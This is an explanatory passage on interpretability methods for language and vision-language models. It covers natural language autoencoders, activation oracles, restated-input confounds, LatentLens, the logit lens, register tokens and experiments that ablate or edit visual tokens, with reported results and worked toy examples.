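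The training method probably explains these mistakes. A description that says "Korean dynastic history" brings the rebuilt vector close to the original, and adding the wrong chronicle probably moves it only a little, so the mistake barely raises the loss. The researchers' deletion test fits this explanation. Removing true claims from a description damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones, and removing false claims on the right subject did more damage than removing unrelated ones. The differences were too noisy to check single claims this way, but general statements about the theme were true more often than specific details, and most of the false details were at least on the right subject.

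Claims that recur at several nearby positions are also more likely to be true. Suppose a true claim has a 60% chance of appearing in a description and a false one has a 20% chance. One appearance then favours the claim by 3 to 1, and appearances at three positions would favour it by 27 to 1 if they were independent. The evidence is weaker than that because neighbouring hidden states are similar and the same verbalizer describes them all. For example, a verbalizer that tends to guess a particular famous king would repeat that mistake across positions.

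Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims in the descriptions by adding a reward for statements that a judge model could confirm. When they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, which avoided errors but didn't tell readers more. Applying it only for the last 50 training rounds made claims substantially more accurate with little loss elsewhere.

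All these checks compare claims with the text that the model received. People want the method for its claims about the model's reasoning, which nobody can check this way. Themes and repetition are sensible guides for those claims too, but the evidence that they work comes from claims about the text. A person who finds something important in a description should confirm it by other means, as the researchers did with the Russian answers.

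### Whether the words only restate the input

A description of a hidden state can be true and still tell a reader nothing new if it only repeats what was in the prompt. Hidden states hold nearly all of the input, and SipIt can recover it exactly, so a model that describes hidden states could do well just by reconstructing the text and commenting on it.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two older methods. *Patchscopes* inserts a single hidden state into a prompt and lets a copy of the model, with no extra training, continue the text. *LIT* trains a copy to answer questions about all the hidden states of one layer. The questions were about facts, such as a country's currency. For comparison, Li and colleagues gave the same questions to a model that saw only the original text.

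| | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Text only, no hidden states | 64% | 68% |

A model with no access to the hidden states did as well or better, so high scores on this test can't show that a method reads anything beyond the input. Li and colleagues then trained another model to recover the input text from the hidden states and answered the questions from the recovered text. This approach matched LIT on most of the six kinds of question.

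In their most worrying test, Li and colleagues trained only the target model on facts about invented people. Both methods scored 0% on all six kinds of fact. When they instead trained only the describing model on the facts, it answered correctly in 12% to 50% of cases, depending on the method and the kind of fact. A faithful translation should have scored 0% in this second case, since the target model had not been trained on the facts.

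This shows that facts in a description can come from the describing model rather than from the vector it describes. The zeros are a little harder to interpret because, in a related test, a simple probe trained directly on the hidden states scored only 18% to 38%, so the facts may be hard to get from those states by any method.

*Activation oracles* continue the line of work that LIT began. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer any question about a vector, and found that more varied training data consistently improved them. Their main example used a model trained to play Taboo, giving hints about a secret word but never saying it. The oracle could name the word even though it is not in the text, so the example avoids the problem of restated input. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still lists restated text among the main obstacles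 to testing such models, because an oracle can often reconstruct the surrounding words and answer from those.

The question also gives an oracle a hint. If someone asks whether the model represents the user as Russian, "yes" is an easy guess. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question shifted the scores by up to 10 percentage points, and some answers were made up but stated confidently. A natural language autoencoder gets no question, so a mention of Russian in its description is better evidence than an oracle's "yes".

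But natural language autoencoders have their own version of the problem. The reconstructor is a copy of the model's first layers, so if the verbalizer quotes the end of the prompt, the reconstructor can produce nearly the right vector by processing the quotation much as the original model did. Bazzani and Mossing tested this on Qwen3-8B. A reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, explained 64% of the variance. An autoencoder that saw the hidden states at 12 neighbouring positions reached about 80%, and its descriptions copied an average of 11.2 tokens in a row from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. Explaining 60% to 80% of the variance is therefore not by itself good evidence of insight into the model, because quoting a dozen tokens can account for most of it.

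Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that rebuilding a vector requires identifying it, which is different from describing it. As an extreme example, the token ID 3 identifies " drink" in the toy vocabulary without describing it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an example from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. Chalnev's descriptions identified the right vector among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple probes classified the same vectors better than the descriptions did.

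Still, the descriptions can't be only restatements, because they also reveal secret words. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested 12 Taboo models, using autoencoders trained on the original models before the secret training. The descriptions named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's vectors from the Taboo model's and recovered the word for most of the models they tried. Bazzani and Mossing found that the word appeared most often at the very start of the model's answer, before the model had given any hints in that answer, which is evidence against the objection that hints in the text give the word away.

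Bazzani and Mossing also found that the descriptions can reveal things that are only implicit in the text. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, a book's historical period and an essay writer's native language, in texts that didn't state the answer. For almost all of the 32 ways they worded the questions, Qwen did better when it read descriptions of its own hidden states than when it read the text. The information must have come from the text, and Claude Opus 4.8 could find much more of it there directly. What the descriptions added was something that Qwen had apparently worked out but couldn't report when asked. (The verbalizer is itself a trained language model, so it may have done some of the working out.)

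More training doesn't reliably make the descriptions include more of this information. Their accuracy about historical period rose early in training and then fell, even as the reconstructions kept improving. Mentions of the technique that Qwen used to solve a mathematics problem followed the same pattern. Training rewards whatever helps rebuild the vector, which can leave less room for information a reader would find useful.

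The hardest thing to learn from the descriptions is how the model uses the information it holds. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen a series of multiple-choice questions with the correct options marked, then one with a wrong option marked. When Qwen got that last question wrong, they tried to tell from the description whether the mark had misled it or it would have made the same mistake anyway. Performance on this test stopped improving after the first fifth of training, and none of their changes to the method helped. They cite Karvonen and others (2026), who found that several methods that read hidden states, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than reading the conversation itself at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behavior.

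## Describing the vectors that come from an image

A visual token has no ID or string, so a person can only compare it with labeled vectors and see which are closest. Krojer and colleagues point out that the common methods all score every reference vector against the visual token and return the labels of the few that score highest. The methods differ in which reference vectors they use.

| Reference vectors | Labels | Score |
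|---|---|---|
| Embedding matrix | Vocabulary entries | Cosine similarity |
| Unembedding matrix (the logit lens) | Vocabulary entries | Dot product |
| Hidden states of words in real sentences (LatentLens) | Words with their sentences | Cosine similarity |

The choice of reference vectors can change the label even in the toy model. Suppose a connector turns part of a photo of a cat at its bowl into the visual token (−0.3, 1.5, 1.5). The closest row of the embedding matrix is " milk", with a cosine similarity of 0.94, against 0.40 for " drink". The toy model uses the same table as its unembedding matrix, and that also gives " milk". But the hidden state at " drink" in "cats drink" is (−0.34, 1.40, 1.40), and its cosine similarity to the visual token is above 0.999, so using it as the reference gives the label "drink", as in "cats drink".

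### The two vocabulary tables

Comparing visual tokens with the embedding matrix works poorly, even though they enter the language model at the same point as text embeddings. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, using photos in which people had marked and named the objects. Only about 2% of the visual tokens inside an object's box had the object's name among their five closest embeddings at the input. The share rose to about 10% after seven layers. The test is strict, because a token from a bus's wheel would fail if it matched "wheel" but not "bus".

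The unembedding matrix has a different problem, which is that it scores what should come next, and that isn't always what the vector stands for. Krojer and colleagues showed a model a picture containing written words. At one visual token, LatentLens gives the label "couch", while the logit lens, which uses the unembedding matrix, gives "potato".

The logit lens can also return mostly punctuation and function words. In *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026), it labels image patches with commas, "a" and "in", even in late layers. After the researchers removed a component tied to text in general, the lens labeled the same patches "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck". These selected examples show that such patches can contain nameable content, but not how often they do.

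### One patch of a tower

LatentLens needs no training but does need a large collection of text. Krojer and colleagues used 2.99 million short descriptions from Visual Genome, a dataset in which people described parts of photos. The language model processes each description as ordinary text, and a program stores the hidden states from eight layers, keeping at most 20 per vocabulary entry in each layer.

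For example, the encoder and the connector turn a patch from a photo of a stone tower into a visual token. The program then computes the token's cosine similarity to every stored vector. The closest vector comes from the word "clocks" in the description "stone tower with gold clocks". The program returns that word and its description, along with the next four matches.

The stored vector at "clocks" also carries information from the words before it, so the label is closer to "gold clocks on a stone tower" than to clocks in general. Similarly, a patch of a building matches "stories" in "building with many stories", where the context rules out the other meaning of the word. The stored description also lets the program print "belfry" when the best match is the middle token of "b", "elf" and "ry", while a vocabulary table could only return "elf".

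Krojer and colleagues checked 50 random examples that already had a fitting label to see whether the preceding words helped. The words improved the label in 64% of the examples, made no difference in 28% and were misleading in 8%.

Preparing the references takes about 13 hours and 26 gigabytes for each language model. A random 1% of the stored vectors works nearly as well as the full set, giving fitting labels for 67% of visual tokens, compared with 72%, in a test on three models.

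### How many tokens get a fitting label

The main test covered 15 models. Nine were the pairings described earlier, each combining CLIP, SigLIP or DINOv2 with OLMo 7B, Qwen2 7B or Llama 3 8B. The other six were finished models. For each model, the researchers took 100 random patches and applied all three methods at several layers. GPT-5 then judged whether any of the top five words fitted the patch.

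To check the judge, the researchers labelled 1,020 cases themselves, and GPT-5 agreed with them on 84.4%. Two judges can also agree by luck, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is 0.68, which implies that chance alone would produce about 51% agreement. This κ is good enough for comparing methods, but about one verdict in six differs from the human one.

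| Where | Embedding matrix | Unembedding matrix | LatentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all 15 models and all layers | 32% | 24% | 68% |
| OLMo pairings, early layers | 34–62% | Under 25% | About 60–85% |
| OLMo pairings, late layers | 34–62% | 60–80% | Down to 53% at the last layer |
| Qwen2 pairings, early layers | Under 20% | Under 25% | About 60–85% |

So most of a Qwen2 model's visual tokens seem unreadable when interpreted with the embedding matrix alone, but readable with LatentLens.

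The finished models vary more. LatentLens found fitting labels for 86% of tokens in Molmo 7B-D and 78% in Molmo 72B, but only 33% to 35% in LLaVA-NeXT 34B and Qwen2.5-VL 32B. The low scores might mean that these models' visual tokens have less content that words can describe, or that LatentLens misses it.

For LLaVA-NeXT, the second explanation is right. Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026), in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, started from the attention heads that a model needs for reading written words in a picture. When they forced these heads in Qwen3-VL 8B to attend to a bird's wing, the model wrote "feathers". They then added up the matrices of the top 10% of such heads and applied the sum L before the logit lens:

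L = Σ W_O W_V, label = logit lens(L h)

W_V is a head's value matrix, and W_O turns the head's result into an update to the residual stream. With the same judge, this *verbalization lens* scored 40.5 percentage points higher than LatentLens on LLaVA-NeXT 34B, averaged over six layers, and about the same as LatentLens on the three other models tested. It produces sensible words from the first layer. The vocabulary table therefore works as a reference, as sentences do, if the vector first goes through the transformation that the model uses to put images into words.

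### What counts as a fit

The 68% figure depends on a generous definition. GPT-5 receives the whole image, with a box covering the patch and its eight neighbours. It accepts words for things in the box, for related ideas and for things elsewhere in the image. Roughly two thirds to three quarters of the words it accepts are for things in the box.

Also, only one of the five words has to fit. If each word had a 20% chance of fitting by luck, independently of the others, at least one would fit in 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% of cases.

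Luck alone can't explain the result. Krojer and colleagues retrained the connector between CLIP and OLMo and tested it during training, with the same references and the same judge. The share of tokens that got a fitting label rose from 12% after 100 steps, when the connector had learned almost nothing, to 71% after 12,000 steps.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a connector only to answer whether an object was at the top or the bottom of the picture. The score fell by 34 points to 38%, and the accepted labels were a few generic words, such as "upper", "background" and "outside", which fit many patches but describe little about any of them. In the main experiment, the most common labels for related ideas were "foreground" and "background", and the most common labels for visible things were colours. A good share of the 68% is therefore correct but uninformative.

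The exact words also depend on the random seed used in training. Retraining the same connector with a different seed barely changed the score, but on average only 2.5 of the top five words stayed the same. As with natural language autoencoders, the general subject is more reliable than the wording.

A high score also doesn't mean that the model describes pictures well. With Llama 3, DINOv2's visual tokens scored higher than SigLIP's (77% against 62%), but the captions scored lower with DINOv2 (4.5 out of 10) than with SigLIP (7.0).

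### Why image vectors match the middle layers

LatentLens also shows which layer of text processing a visual token resembles most. One would expect visual tokens at the input to match text from the earliest layers. Instead, with OLMo and SigLIP, most of their closest matches come from layer 8. With Qwen2 and SigLIP, the closest matches come from layer 16, whatever layer the visual token is from. All six finished models show a similar jump, though in Qwen2-VL 7B it goes only to layer 4. (The stored layers include 4, 8, 16 and 24 but none in between, so these positions are approximate.)

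A likely reason is that the language model needs several layers to put a word together and place it in context, whereas the image encoder has already combined each patch with the rest of the picture. The connector therefore seems to learn to produce vectors like the language model's vectors for words in context, not its word embeddings. This would also explain why a simple connector is enough. Replacing the three-layer MLP with a single matrix changed the share of fitting labels by only 0.2 points.

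The imitation starts in the earliest layers. After 1,000 training steps, 67% of visual tokens in the first two layers had fitting labels, compared with 17% in the deeper layers the researchers tested.

Visual tokens also change less than text tokens as they pass through the model. A text token's cosine similarity to its own embedding often falls below 0.4 by layer 4, while a visual token's similarity to its starting vector often stays above 0.8 until the middle layers. This may be partly because visual tokens are often 10 to 100 times as long as text vectors. A layer that adds (0, 1) turns (1, 0) by 45 degrees but (100, 0) by only 0.6 degrees.

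Fan and colleagues shrank the visual token vectors to 1% of their length. The early layers then changed these vectors much as they change text vectors, but the model became worse at understanding images. The researchers also retrained LLaVA-1.5 7B so that visual tokens skipped the early layers. Its average score was 52.7 normally, 53.3 when the tokens entered at layer 5, and 51.3 when they entered at layer 10. The early layers apparently contribute little to processing images, at least in this model, which fits the idea that visual tokens arrive in a form suited to later layers.

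### Patches that hold the whole picture

A label for a patch is misleading if the vector describes something other than the patch. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found such vectors in DINOv2 and other image encoders. In a large DINOv2 model, about 2% of patches ended up with vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest, mostly in plain background areas. The researchers trained simple probes on single vectors:

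| What the probe had to identify | Ordinary patch | Patch with a very long vector |
|---|---|---|
| The patch's position | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| The type of aircraft in the photo | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| The type of car in the photo | 10.8% | 85.2% |

The vector from a patch of empty sky could therefore be more useful for identifying the plane than for locating the patch in the picture. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the encoder reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. When they gave the encoder a few extra vectors, called *registers*, to use instead, the very long patch vectors disappeared.

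That remedy requires retraining the encoder. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the long vectors in one CLIP-style encoder to fewer than ten neurons in a single layer. They removed the long vectors from the patches without retraining by moving those neurons' activity to one added token. The encoder does need the storage, because switching the neurons off instead reduced its accuracy at classifying images by about 20%.

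Fan and colleagues dispute that these long vectors hold anything useful. In the CLIP encoder they studied, the average long vector was nearly the same for every image, with cosine similarities above 0.99. But a probe could still learn to read small differences between such similar vectors. For example, (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998 but differ clearly in their second number. The stronger evidence is that removing the tokens with long vectors before they reached the language model didn't lower its scores. Even so, those vectors may well hold information about the whole image that this language model doesn't use.

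### Removing and editing visual tokens

Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the model uses anything their labels name. The evidence about what the model uses comes from experiments that change the visual tokens.

In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) replaced selected visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5 with an average vector and asked the model about a small object in the picture. The table shows the share of previously correct answers that became wrong.

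| Tokens replaced (average number) | Describing the image | Yes-or-no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object's own (13) | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| The object's and their direct neighbours (33) | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| The most important according to gradients (40) | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random (40) | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Those with very long vectors (3) | 5% | 0% | 3% |

Most of the information the model needs is therefore in tokens at or near the object's place in the picture, not in the background tokens that store global content. But removing only the object's own tokens made the model lose far fewer correct answers than also removing the neighbouring tokens, so some of the information about an object seems to be in the tokens around it. The test also favours local information, because Neo and colleagues kept only pictures in which the model failed to recognize the object once they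 had covered it with noise. In ordinary photos, the surroundings often reveal what the object is.

The logit lens's labels didn't reliably show which image tokens the model used. In the best layer for each image, the logit lens gave the object's name at only 24% of the object's patches on average, although the model depended on that region. In a picture of apples, the lens gave numbers at some background tokens, as if the model had stored a count there. Removing those tokens didn't change the model's description, and the numbers still appeared.

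Many visual tokens seem to do nothing. Fan and colleagues found that about 30% of the visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5 7B were nearly the same in every image and received little attention. Removing them raised the model's average score from 52.7 to 53.7, while removing the same number of other visual tokens lowered it to 50.1. A person who tries to label every patch will therefore spend some effort on vectors with nothing to describe.

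Editing a token is a more specific test than removing it. Feucht and colleagues used an approximate inverse of their matrix L to find a direction in the hidden states for each word. They then measured how much of one concept each visual token contained, removed it and added a different one:

h → h − λ v_old + α λ v_new, where λ = (h · v_old) / |v_old|²

If a token contains none of the old concept, λ is zero and nothing changes. After the researchers replaced "ant" with "iPod", Qwen3-VL 2B described a glossy, reddish-brown iPod "resting on a green plant stem". As with the edited couplet, mentioning the new word is weak evidence by itself, especially since the researchers added the new concept at four times the strength of the old one. The description also kept the ant's colour and the plant, which is stronger evidence. They report these edits only for Qwen3-VL models.

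A model can also fail to use information that its visual tokens contain. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers about the colour, material or shape of an object, such as calling a red traffic light green. They used the logit lens at every layer to check whether the right word, here "red", ranked above competing words at the object's patches. They found evidence for both the object and the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6 7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL 7B's.

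Because the probe can be wrong, they also calculated a lower bound:

1 − (share of errors where the probe finds nothing) / (the same share after making the object harder to see)

The bounds are 77.5% and 61.0%, assuming the altered images are a fair stand-in for missing evidence. The probe has an easier task than the model, since the researchers tell it where the object is and which word to look for. But increasing the model's attention to the object corrected errors twice as often when the probe had found evidence as when it hadn't. Where the probe had found evidence, a person reading the labels could have known that the light was red while the model answered "green".
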